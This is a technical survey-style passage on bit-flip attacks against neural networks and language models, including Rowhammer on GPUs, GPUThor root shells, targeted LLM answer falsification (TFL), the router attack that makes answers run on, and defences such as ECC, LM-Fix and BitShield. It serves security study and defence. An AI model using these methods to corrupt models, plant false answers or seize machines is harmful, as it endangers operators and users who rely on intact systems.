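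The accuracies in the table assume that every chosen bit flips. Yao and colleagues describe their live attacks on VGG-16 in the most detail. Three different sets of bit flips, with 13, 18 and 20 flips, each lowered the model's accuracy to just under 11%. The hammering took between 66 and 96 seconds. The attacker first has to map the weak cells, which took much longer, about five hours for each of the module's 16 banks (sections of the chip with their own rows).

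The attack did not need most of the module's weak cells. Yao and colleagues repeated the search on four CIFAR-10 networks using only a random tenth, hundredth or thousandth of those cells. With a tenth, all four networks still failed. With a hundredth, ResNet-20 kept 15.75% accuracy. With a thousandth, the attack fell short on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 but still broke AlexNet and VGG-11. ResNet-20 held out best, and it had also needed the most bit flips when all the weak cells were available. Yao and colleagues found ResNets more robust in general, but they attributed ResNet-20's resistance in this test to its small size, because it occupies few memory pages and so gives the attacker little choice of bits.

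Yao and colleagues tested a defence on VGG-16 by protecting the bits that the search had found and then searching again. After ten rounds of this, the attack still worked about as well. Selective protection worked much better for Galil and colleagues, but they protected up to 1% of the weights, which would be over a million in VGG-16. Ten rounds probably protected a few hundred bits at most. Yao and colleagues also suggest keeping the first and last few layers in the processor's cache, where Rowhammer can't reach them, because most of the chosen bits were in those layers. They didn't test this, and T-BFA still succeeded when its designers barred it from the last layer, which suggests that the search would move to other layers.

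The test machine had a desktop processor from 2012 and DDR3 memory. Memory makers added their own Rowhammer protection starting with the next generation, DDR4, so these results are weak evidence about newer machines.

### Lasers on microcontrollers

A laser can disturb a small chip directly, but the attacker needs physical access to the device and usually has to open the chip's package. In *DeepLaser* (2018), Breier and colleagues used a laser to disrupt a microcontroller while it computed activation functions, which made a small network misclassify its inputs without changing its weights.

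In 2023, Dumont and colleagues used a laser to carry out a variant of the Bit-Flip Attack on a neural network's weights in a 32-bit microcontroller. The laser alters a weight as the chip reads it from flash memory. The stored copy stays intact, so the fault lasts only for that read. The laser can only turn 0s into 1s, so they used simulations with that restriction to choose the most sensitive bits.

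The restriction limits how an attacker with this laser can change int8 weights. Setting the top bit lowers a positive weight by 128 steps, but has no effect on a negative weight, whose top bit is already 1. Setting any other bit raises the weight by at most 64 steps. Rowhammer can change bits from 0 to 1 in some cells and from 1 to 0 in others.

### From model weights to the whole machine

Graphics card memory is harder to hammer than a computer's main memory. According to *GPUHammer*, this memory refreshes its rows every 32 milliseconds or less, which leaves less time to drain a cell, and it may contain undisclosed defences. The researchers still produced bit flips on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and used them to alter model weights. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that accuracy fell from 80%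 to 0.1%.

Only about two flips per bank were found, too few for an attacker to assemble a set like DeepHammer's. The attacker has to rely instead on weights that a single flip can ruin, such as floating-point weights with a vulnerable exponent bit.

Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, followed in spring 2026. They altered the card's page tables instead of model weights. A page table lists which physical memory each program may use, so changing an entry can give a program access to other programs' memory. All three then reached the computer's main memory and took over the machine. heise online's *GPUBreach* describes how that attack ended in a root shell, a command line with full control of the system.

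GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only when the computer's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) was turned off. The IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. GPUBreach bypassed the IOMMU by also exploiting errors in Nvidia's driver.

For a model's owner, a takeover of the machine is worse than a direct attack on the weights. A few bit flips in a page table are enough to give an attacker root access, and the attacker can then rewrite the model file, change every weight by any amount and replace the stored hash. Defences that raise the number of weight flips needed from 13 to 31, or even to 2,519, make no difference to this attack.

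### GPUThor and error correction

In July 2025, Nvidia advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC). On these workstation cards, ECC appears to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair a single flipped bit in such a block. It can detect two flips but not repair them, so the card stops all running programs until someone resets it. Three flips can produce the same check result as one flip somewhere else. The card then changes a bit that was correct and keeps running with four errors in the block.

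ECC therefore works as long as flips are too rare to share a block. If F flips fall at random in one gigabyte, which has N = 67.1 million blocks of 16 bytes, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

F² / 2N

so a hundred times as many flips means 10,000 times as many pairs. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, increased F enormously. Earlier attacks on graphics cards spent as much time on decoy rows, which keep the chip's built-in protection busy, as on the rows next to their target. GPUThor concentrates on the rows that do the damage. The last column of the table scales up the pairs that Lin and colleagues found with ECC off:

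| Attack | Card | Flips per GB | Pairs expected per GB | Pairs found per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | 0.000002 | – |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | 0.000002 | – |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | 0.00002 | – |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | 0.004 | – |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 | 39 | 52 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 | 42 | 60 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | 98 | 106 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 | 1,062 | 1,224 |

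The simple formula comes close to the measured numbers and also explains why ECC stopped the earlier attacks. It predicts that GDDRHammer would produce about 0.2 pairs on an entire 48-gigabyte A6000. Sims wrote in the spring, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, that ECC could only slow such attacks, but Lin and colleagues say it was enough to stop all four.

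GPUThor's headline figure of up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000, a less vulnerable card. When both attacks ran on the same card, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. On the A5000, GPUThor produced about 1.4 flips per 4-kilobyte page, more than DeepHammer had on its DDR3 module.

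Lin and colleagues demonstrated a GPUThor root shell with ECC enabled on only one of their four cards, the A6000. Press reports say GPUThor defeats ECC on all four, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says it opens a root shell on each with ECC enabled. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider didn't let the team turn ECC on. The pairs of flips the team found on those cards with ECC off make it likely that uncorrectable errors would occur with ECC on, but root access is a further step. The A4000 and A4500 had no triple flips in the areas tested.

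On the A6000 with ECC on, four banks produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent triple flip. The two led to different attacks:

- The triple flip gave the attacker control of the host computer even with the IOMMU enabled, because the card reported a successful repair and kept running.
- After an uncorrectable error, the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped. That was long enough to take over the host, but only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions.

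Finding usable flips took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption needs less preparation. Uncorrectable errors occurred about once an hour, and if each reset takes a cloud operator 0.3 hours, the card is unavailable 22.7% of the time.

Lin and colleagues didn't use these flips to alter a model's weights, and ECC would still make that difficult. ECC repairs single flips in the weights, and a double flip stops the card within milliseconds, which the operator will notice. Only a triple flip leaves a lasting change, and the attacker would need one in a block of weights that matters, but four banks yielded only one triple flip. An attacker who wants to corrupt a model on a card with ECC would do better to take over the machine first.

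### What the defences prevent and what they cost

ECC stops nearly all single-bit weight attacks, but it takes 6.25% of the card's memory and slows the card by up to 10%. Operators can also use its error counts as an alarm, since an attacker causes many corrected errors before causing an uncorrectable one. However, Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand.

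Memory makers have built a protection called target row refresh into their chips since DDR4. The chip keeps track of heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, which restores the lost charge before a bit flips. It does this in time already set aside for routine refreshes, so it barely slows the memory. But that time allows only a few extra refreshes, and the chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers use more decoy rows than it can track. Lin and colleagues found that their cards made these extra refreshes about once every 72 refresh intervals, whereas earlier researchers had assumed once in every interval.

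Refresh management gives the chip more time for protective refreshes when rows are accessed heavily. Sims considers it more effective than target row refresh. He notes that the DDR5 and GDDR6 standards include it, but that studies found no DDR5 processors that implemented it. The extra refreshes take time away from normal reading and writing. Lin and colleagues recommend refresh management along with a newer method that counts accesses to every row, but they say it is unknown how much refresh management would slow a graphics card.

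These three protections treat all data alike, whereas DNN-Defender, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is specific to neural networks. It swaps the rows that hold the most important weights with other rows inside the memory chip. Copying a row restores its charge, and moving it separates it from the neighbour that the attacker has been hammering. The swaps take memory time, so DNN-Defender gives priority to the weights that a gradient search would target. It needs no retraining and doesn't lower accuracy, but it needs memory that can copy rows internally on command, which ordinary modules don't officially support.

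DNN-Defender reports that its defence makes a targeted attack no more effective than random flips. This protects the int8 weights of a quantised network well, but CoarseHammer showed that random flips are enough if they land in the high-precision biases. DNN-Defender's priority list would therefore have to include those biases too. The defence also does not protect page tables, which hold no weights.

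Enabling the IOMMU limits what a compromised card can do to the rest of the computer but doesn't prevent bit flips in the card's own memory, where the weights are stored.

Nvidia's latest notice, dated 21 August 2026, combines several of these measures. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among US researchers, summarised it for its members. Nvidia recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, but says ECC alone isn't a complete defence and a driver update can't fully fix a hardware weakness. It also advises operators to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, review how users share cards, and choose data centre products where security matters most.

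### Hardware that remains untested

The evidence for that last recommendation is limited. GPUThor produced no flips on the A30, a data centre card with stacked HBM2 memory, or on the newer L4, L40 and RTX 4090. It also failed on the A10, which has the same processor design as the A6000 and, according to OSG, GDDR6 memory. A card's processor design and memory type are therefore not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards, using patterns developed for other cards, and say that a different attack might succeed.

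They leave HBM3 and GDDR7, the memory in newer cards, to future work. Both types have error correction inside the memory chip, but other researchers have produced bit flips in DDR5 memory with the same feature, so it doesn't guarantee protection. All five graphics-card attacks were on Nvidia hardware, and none showed flips in HBM.

Sims wrote in spring 2026 that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory, and OSG's account of Nvidia's August notice mentions none. Silent changes to weights would be hard to recognise as an attack, so the absence of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for attacks that crash a machine. The Next Web reports that GPUThor's exploit code will become public on 15 November 2026.

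## Bit flips in large language models

A large language model has hundreds of times as many weights as a typical image classifier, and its size seems to help it withstand random damage. In each of 1,000 trials, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped about 15.7 million random bits in an int8 copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which has roughly seven billion weights. The model survived 96.6% of the trials. But they also found a single bit that ruins the same model when flipped alone.

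They measured the damage by perplexity. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in six has a perplexity of 6. The single flip raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000, and another one raised Llama-2-7B's from 5.18 to 21,800. Liu and Chen count anything above 100 as a failure.

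Such bits are very rare, but an attacker who can search for them needs only one. Each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping in the random trials, so if each failure came from a single fatal bit, a 3.4% failure rate would imply about 115 fatal bits among 52 billion.

### Why a single weight can matter so much

In a linear layer, changing a weight changes the output by the change in the weight times that weight's input. Most inputs in a language model are small, but a few channels carry far larger values, which researchers call activation outliers. In one layer of the small model OPT-125M, Liu and Chen found a channel that reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

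The fatal bit in Qwen2.5-7B belongs to a weight whose input peaks at 141. At an int8 scale of 0.01, flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight by 1.28. That would change the output by up to 180 on this channel, but by only 0.26 on a channel with an input of 0.2. All three fatal bits that Liu and Chen examined closely were on channels in the top 0.3% of their layers. Three cases are too few to show that every fatal bit works this way, but they explain why having billions of other weights doesn't protect a model.

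### Narrowing the search

The Bit-Flip Attack computes gradients repeatedly, which takes a lot of memory and computation at this scale. *Invisible Hands* estimates that computing the gradient for LLaMA-3-8B takes about 68 gigabytes of graphics memory: 16 for the weights, 32 for the gradients and 20 for intermediate values. Time is also a problem, since scoring every possible flip in Qwen3-8B by brute force could take months, according to *TFL*.

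GenBFA, which Das and colleagues published in 2024, uses an evolutionary search. It keeps a pool of candidate sets of flips, discards the weaker ones and creates new ones by combining and altering the rest. *SilentStriker* (2025) explains that GenBFA first uses a sensitivity score to find a small set of critical weights. Three flips were enough to break an int8 LLaMA3-8B. But GenBFA still needs gradients and the memory to compute them.

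*SBFA* (2025) looks for one decisive flip. It ranks weights by

score = |gradient| × largest allowed change from one flip

where a change is allowed only if the new weight stays between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. The limit rules out flips that turn a weight into an enormous number and may crash the program. When the researchers behind *TFL* tried an older gradient search on three bfloat16 models, the first flip caused a fatal error on all three. The limit also has a consequence for defenders: Abumandour's range check, which repairs float32 weights that fall outside the model's normal range, would not notice a flip that stays inside it.

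The search avoids scoring every weight by sorting each layer's weights by gradient and stopping early. Suppose it is keeping the 100 best candidates, and the lowest score among its current 100 is 0.30. In a layer whose weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, no allowed flip can move a weight by more than 1.0, so a weight with a gradient of 0.25 can't score above 0.25. The search can skip that weight and every weight after it in the layer. *TFL*, which comes from the same researchers and uses the same search, takes about 500 seconds to choose each flip in Qwen3-8B. Ranking takes 151 of those seconds, and testing the best candidates takes most of the rest.

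*Invisible Hands* replaces the gradient with activation outliers. On the public stand-in for the victim's model, the attacker picks the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, as measured by their standard deviation. Within that layer, the attacker ranks each weight by

score = |weight| × size of its input over the whole sample

and then tests top-bit flips in the highest-ranked weights. This needs about 34 gigabytes for LLaMA-3-8B, half as much as the gradient. (The paper also claims an eight- to tenfold saving, which its own estimates don't support.)

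On six int8 models, at most 16 flips pushed perplexity above 100. Four-bit storage didn't prevent the attack either:

| 4-bit model | Flips | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | MMLU accuracy before | MMLU accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 13.8 | 665 | 39.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 12 | 11.4 | 4,074 | 50.1% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 16.9 | 236,807 | 41.4% | 24.7% |
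| Mistral-7B | 24 | 13.8 | 139 | 56.9% | 22.9% |

All four models ended up at about the level of guessing on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options. The larger Llama needed more flips than the smaller one, but Mistral-7B needed the most, so size alone doesn't predict how many flips a model needs.

The attacker chose the flips using one set of questions, and the same flips damaged the models on other tasks. The paper claims that the flips also work on a fine-tuned victim whose exact weights the attacker has never seen. Its experiments support this claim only indirectly, because they vary the test questions and not the victim's weights. CoarseHammer's results on four language models are more direct evidence that an attack can succeed without access to the victim's weights.

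### From gibberish to chosen answers

GenBFA and *SBFA* usually make a model produce gibberish, which users notice at once. *SilentStriker* aims for wrong answers that still read fluently. *TFL* aims to falsify only the answers to chosen questions. For two int8 models, *TFL* reports these scores out of 100 on reading comprehension, school mathematics and trivia:

| Model | Attack | Flips | Reading (DROP) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
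|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GenBFA | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SBFA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SilentStriker | 50 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TFL | 13 | 56 | 65 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | GenBFA | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | SBFA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | SilentStriker | 50 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | TFL | 4 | 76 | 81 | 48 |

The 50 flips are a fixed setting, and GenBFA can succeed with far fewer. In *SBFA*'s comparison, it broke int8 models with three or four flips. Models attacked with SilentStriker score almost as badly as the collapsed models, so its only advantage is that their answers look normal.

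*TFL* calls its side effects minor but gives no scores for the intact models. Another attack in the same comparison gives some reason to doubt this, because it left the two models with trivia scores of 61 and 68 after 50 flips. The intact models presumably scored at least about as well, which would mean that TFL lowered each model's trivia score by 20 points or more.

TFL's loss counts only the tokens that make up the false answer. For each of the 100 best candidates, the attacker then computes

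score = relative fall in the target loss − relative harm on unrelated data

If a flip cuts the target loss from 7.5 to 3.0 and lowers accuracy on unrelated questions from 70% to 63%, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. (The text of the paper says that the lowest score wins, but with its formula the best flip has the highest.)

Less plausible false answers take more bit flips to plant. One flip made a bfloat16 Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth US president, as the first. Making it answer "Sakiko", an unrelated Japanese name, took eight. The intact model's average loss per token was 7.50 for the Harrison answer, a probability of about one in 1,800, and 15.39 for "Sakiko", about one in five million. Planting an implausible president and an invented mountain together took 32 flips and left the reading score at 52, compared with 76 for the plausible pair.

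Those two questions, about the first president and the highest mountain, are the only targets in the experiments. The researchers also prepared a Rowhammer machine with 8 gigabytes of DDR3 memory but report no model scores from it. An eight-billion-weight model would fill all of that memory even with int8 weights.

Bit flips can cause subtle damage besides changing factual answers. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that a few flips can weaken a model's safety training.

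### Answers that don't end

Some language models divide part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, found that some experts are mainly active when the model is about to end its answer. If the router stops selecting them, the model keeps writing, which increases the bill for a customer who pays by the token.

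The attacker finds these experts by comparing how often the router picks each one at the end of an answer and elsewhere. An expert picked for 90% of endings but 10% of other tokens scores 0.8. The attacker then flips three bits in the router for each selected expert. The search took only about 16 seconds per expert, because the attacker can save the router's inputs once and recalculate only the scores.

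The headline result, an average increase of 5,912% in output length, came from switching experts off by hand, not from bit flips. Two of the 16 combinations of model and task account for 70% of that average. Bit flips targeting two experts in each model lengthened the output of Mixtral and Phi-3.5 by an average of 139% across four tasks. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 18 flips lengthened the output by up to 87,300%. Output was limited to 1,024 tokens, so an increase that large was possible only because the intact model's output was about one token long.

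For GPT-OSS-20B, flipping bits gave results identical to switching experts off. This is plausible, since a large enough change to a router bias could exclude an expert just as completely. The researchers didn't flip bits on real hardware. A cap on output length limits the compute used for each answer but doesn't restore the model.

### What perplexity misses

Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can hide an error in the one that matters. Suppose a model gives every token in a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2.00. If a bit flip lowers the probability of the decisive token, perhaps a name or a number, to 0.001, perplexity rises only to 2.13. Perplexity on general text unrelated to the targeted question may not change at all.

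Repetition can even lower perplexity, because a loop is easy to predict. When Lin, Zheng and colleagues switched off 37 experts in Mixtral, its perplexity on a task of summarising chats fell from 1.39 to 1.18. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, fell from 0.362 to 0.086. Values this close to 1 suggest that they measured perplexity on the model's own output. Their results for actual flips include these:

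| Model and experts attacked | Task | Score before | Score after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 6 | film review sentiment | 91.9% | 2.0% | 1.69 | 1.81 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 6 | news topics | 81.0% | 38.0% | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| Mixtral, 37 | news topics | 83.8% | 80.0% | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 40 | chat summaries (ROUGE-1) | 0.364 | 0.025 | 1.38 | 5.3 million |

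DeepSeek's sentiment score fell by 90 points while its perplexity barely changed. A score of 2% is far below chance for a task with two possible answers, so the model had probably stopped giving either answer. Mixtral's perplexity rose more, yet its score fell by less than four points. An alarm based on perplexity would catch the collapse in the last row, but a threshold low enough to catch the one in the first row would also raise false alarms. Operators also need to check known answers and output length, though even those checks would miss TFL unless one of the questions was its target.

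### Forget and Rewire

Forget and Rewire (Nazari et al., 2024) makes a transformer depend less on its most important connections. It repurposes connections that the model barely uses, giving them some of the important connections' work. This needs no retraining, but the program has to apply the new wiring every time the model runs.

Liu and Chen tested Forget and Rewire on eight language models, running the Bit-Flip Attack's search on each model with and without the defense. The undefended models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. The defense raised the number of flips needed for six of the eight models, but all eight still passed 100 within 46 flips.

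They also tested an attacker who knows the wiring and wants to reproduce one of the fatal single-bit faults. The attacker needed one to six flips. On their graphics card, the defence made the models take 1.5 to 3.2 times as long to produce each token and slowed prompt processing even more. These figures come from a competing team's implementation, and Nazari and colleagues had tested smaller models on other hardware, so the slowdown may reflect the software as much as the method.

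### LM-Fix: detection and repair

LM-Fix checks a model's weights for changes without altering them. After each answer, but before the user sees it, the program runs a fixed test prompt through the model and compares the raw scores for the next token with a stored copy. Any difference means something is corrupt. Because the program compares scores, it can detect corruption even when the model's text still reads well. It can also catch faults in the processor's cache.

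A longer test prompt detects more flips but takes more time. Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model, in ten models:

| Length of test prompt | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8.1% to 47.6% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The paper's abstract claims over 94% detection, but the rate was below 94% for five of the ten models at 200 tokens. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. They are probably harmless, although perplexity alone is weak evidence for that.

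To repair a fault, LM-Fix finds the damaged layer, narrows the fault down to rows and columns of that layer's weight table, and solves equations for the original values. Suppose two 8-bit integer weights are 3 and 7, and the stored result for test inputs of 1 and 2 is 3 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 17. Flipping the top bit of the 7 makes it −121, and the result becomes −239. Dividing the difference of −256 by the input of 2 gives a change of −128 in the weight, so the original was −121 + 128 = 7. LM-Fix treats floating-point weights as integers too, which avoids rounding errors.

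The repair data take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory and can restore up to 50 weights per layer. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that repairing the weights is over 100 times as fast as reloading the model. The defence detected and repaired every flip in tests with two published attacks, but they didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could tamper with the stored results or look for flips that the test prompt doesn't reveal. A mixture-of-experts model would have more of these flips, because a fixed prompt reaches only some of the experts. None of the ten tested models has that design.

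### Rotated Robustness

Liu and Chen's own defence spreads the activation outliers over many channels. It multiplies a layer's inputs X by a rotation Q and its weights W by the reverse rotation, which leaves the output unchanged apart from rounding:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW), because QQᵀ = 1

For two channels, the rotation replaces inputs a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and does the same to their weights. Take inputs of 6 and 0.2 and weights of 0.05 and 0.30, which give an output of 0.36:

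| | First input | Second input | First weight | Second weight | Output | Effect of moving the first weight by 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 6.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 7.68 |
| After rotation | 4.38 | 4.10 | 0.247 | −0.177 | 0.36 | 5.61 |

Mixing two channels shrinks an outlier only a little, but spreading it over 2,048 channels divides it by √2,048, or about 45. The peak of 141 in Qwen2.5-7B would contribute only about 3 to each channel. To save time, the defence mixes the most extreme channels more thoroughly than the others. The weights need rotating only once, before deployment, and the model needs no retraining.

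Liu and Chen compared it with QuaRot, an older rotation method designed to make quantisation more accurate:

| Defence | Flips before perplexity passed 100 | Extra storage | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time per new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 | – | – | – |
| Forget and Rewire | at most 46 | 1.4% | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |
| QuaRot | 40, 43 and 80 on three small models; over 100 on five others | 0.02% to 0.1% | 14% to 68% | 4% to 15% |
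| Rotated Robustness | 79 and 99 on two small models; over 100 on six others | 0.1% to 0.6% | 5% to 14% | 0.5% to 10% |

Much of the protection comes from rotation in general. The new method does better than the other rotation method on the three small models and slows prompt processing less. After 100 flips, a defended Qwen2.5-7B still scored close to its original accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Neither rotation method failed in any random-flip trial.

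The search behind these figures used the gradients of the rotated weights, so the defence doesn't depend on the attacker targeting the original ones. Liu and Chen separately tested an attacker who knows the rotation, but only on reproducing a known single-bit fault, which took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips. Such an attacker could look for a new fault instead, and Liu and Chen acknowledge that these numbers aren't a minimum for every possible attack.

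Liu and Chen also tested only attacks meant to make the model collapse, and only flips in the int8 weights of linear layers. The rotation doesn't protect normalisation values, which CoarseHammer targets, or the scale factors, each of which affects a whole group of weights. The defence also adds a new target, the stored list that gives the order in which to mix the channels. One wrong entry could send an input to the wrong weights, and Liu and Chen assume that the attacker can't alter the list.

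## Bit flips outside the weights

A model can give wrong answers even when every weight is intact. Its output also depends on the program that multiplies inputs by weights, the shared libraries that program calls and, in a language model, the intermediate results stored while it writes an answer. All of these are in memory too, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them.

Developers often run a model inside a framework such as PyTorch, which reads a description of the layers and calls a ready-made routine for each one. A deep learning compiler can instead turn the model into an executable, a standalone program with its own machine code for every layer. That code determines how many times each loop repeats and where the program reads and writes its numbers.

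### Models compiled to executables

In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked this code without changing the weights. They used TVM and Glow to compile 16 executables from the image classifiers ResNet50, GoogLeNet, DenseNet121 and LeNet, and from DCGAN, which generates pictures of digits. They counted a bit in the code as vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced a classifier to guessing, or badly distorted DCGAN's pictures, without crashing the program. The executables had an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits each, and about 2% of all code bits were vulnerable.

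Quantisation gave little protection. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 classifiers compiled with TVM, including a Rowhammer attack on real memory:

| Network | Bits of code | Vulnerable bits | Mean flips in the real attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 311,808 | 8,091 | 1.4 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| ResNet50, quantised | 728,712 | 15,846 | 1.6 | 86.9% | 9.6% |
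| GoogLeNet | 903,408 | 23,136 | 1.4 | 84.8% | 10.0% |
| GoogLeNet, quantised | 1,384,904 | 11,588 | 1.4 | 84.6% | 11.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 1,317,424 | 35,109 | 1.0 | 80.0% | 11.4% |
| DenseNet121, quantised | 2,666,280 | 13,944 | 1.6 | 78.5% | 10.2% |

The quantised versions have a smaller share of vulnerable bits but much more code because they need extra steps to convert between number formats. Limiting how much a weight can change doesn't help when the program reads the wrong number or skips the calculation.

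Chen and colleagues examined individual flips by hand. One flip changed a test that stops surplus threads (parallel strands of the program), so every thread stopped and the layer's work was never done. Another made the program write its results two bytes away from the right place. When the program read them back, 0.69 had become about 169 million, a spike like the ones that exponent flips cause in float32 weights.

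### Attacking without the weights

The attacker in this study knows the model's architecture and compiler but not its weights. The attack still works because many vulnerable bits, which Chen and colleagues call superbits, stay vulnerable when the weights change. To find them, the attacker trains ten copies of the architecture on random noise with arbitrary labels, compiles them, and keeps only the bits that are vulnerable in all ten. About 70% of these bits also worked on the victim, compared with about 2% of bits chosen at random. The search took an average of 41.4 hours per executable, but the attacker can reuse the result on any model with the same architecture and compiler.

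The copies have to be trained, even if only on noise. A trained network relies heavily on some inputs and largely ignores others, so skipping part of a calculation is likely to change its output. A network with random weights relies on its inputs more evenly, so the same flip may make no difference.

Chen and colleagues attacked nine executables five times each on a machine with DDR4 memory. They needed an average of 1.4 flips, succeeded on the first flip in 71.1% of runs and never crashed the program. The average counts attempts, because flipping one superbit is supposed to be enough and the attacker tries another only if that fails. A success rate of about 70% per attempt implies about 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.4 attempts.

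Having many possible targets also makes it easier to find a memory cell that can flip one of them. The researchers found 17,366 flippable bits in 256 megabytes of memory, or about one for every four pages. An attacker who needs to flip one exact bit of code would find, on average, only about 0.27 pages with a weak cell in the right position and direction. But ResNet50 has 4,334 bits that were vulnerable in all three versions trained on real datasets, so the attacker would find roughly 1,150 usable matches between those bits and weak cells. CoarseHammer benefits in the same way when it accepts any bit of a high-precision tensor.

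Chen and colleagues compare their 1.4 flips with 14.3 for the Bit-Flip Attack, 23.63 for the version of T-BFA that pushes every image into one class, and 12.25 for DeepHammer. They took the averages for those three attacks from the original papers and didn't rerun the attacks on their own executables. The networks, datasets and hardware limits differ, so the comparison is only rough.

Those three attacks also targeted quantised networks, while six of the nine executables in the physical test were full-precision. The three quantised executables needed an average of 1.5 flips, which is a fairer comparison and still far fewer than those attacks needed. For full-precision networks, the main advantage is that the attacker doesn't need the weights. Hong and colleagues showed in 2019 that a single flip in float32 weights can ruin a network, although Chen and colleagues believe they were the first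 to report this.

### Why weight checks miss code flips

Defences that hash the weights, embed a fingerprint in them or plant decoys among them don't detect a bit flip in the code, because the weights haven't changed. The decoys in NeuroPots also don't attract this attacker, because the attacker never computes a gradient. Aegis doesn't check the weights, but its random exits need a program that can choose its path at run time, which the compilers don't support.

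A check compiled into the executable is itself code, so a bit flip can also disable it. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flip makes a function return early, skipping the rest of the function, including any checksum comparison there.

### BitShield

BitShield comes from the same six researchers as the attack. It adds two protections during compilation and needs no retraining.

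BitShield's first defense is a set of canaries, one before each layer. A canary computes a checksum of the program's code, compares it with the correct value and crashes the program if they differ. An attacker could disable a canary with another bit flip, so BitShield doesn't rely on canaries alone.

The second protection, the semantic integrity guard, looks for unusual behaviour in the network itself. For each input, it measures how strongly the last layer's weights would have to be pushed to turn the network's answer back into a random guess. Let y be the network's probabilities, u the list that gives every class the same probability, and z the outputs of the layer before. The guard computes the gradient of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities,

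D(u, y) = Σ uᵢ log(uᵢ / yᵢ)

and adds up its absolute values. For an ordinary last layer, the total works out as

‖g‖₁ = ‖y − u‖₁ × ‖z‖₁

or the network's confidence times the activity that produced it. The guard raises an alarm if this total leaves the range seen on the training data, which the defender widens by 30% of the distance from the average to each end. If the training totals run from 10 to 40 with an average of 20, the permitted range is 7 to 46.

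With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and outputs in z that add up to 20, the total is 1.13 × 20 ≈ 22.7, which is normal. A code flip that leaves z full of zeros makes the total 0, and a value of 169 million in z makes it enormous, so either triggers the alarm. But if a changed weight in the last layer moves the 0.90 from "cat" to "dog" without changing z, the total is still 22.7. This probably explains why the guard is less reliable against weight attacks.

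BitShield ties the guard's calculation to the code checksum, so there is no single comparison an attacker could skip to disable the guard. The compiler scrambles the guard's weights by XORing them with the correct checksum, and XORing again with the same value restores them. For example, if a weight is 00000101 and the checksum is 01100000, the scrambled weight is 01100101, and applying 01100000 again restores 00000101. If altered code gives a checksum of 11100000, the result is 10000101 instead, and the guard's total probably leaves its normal range.

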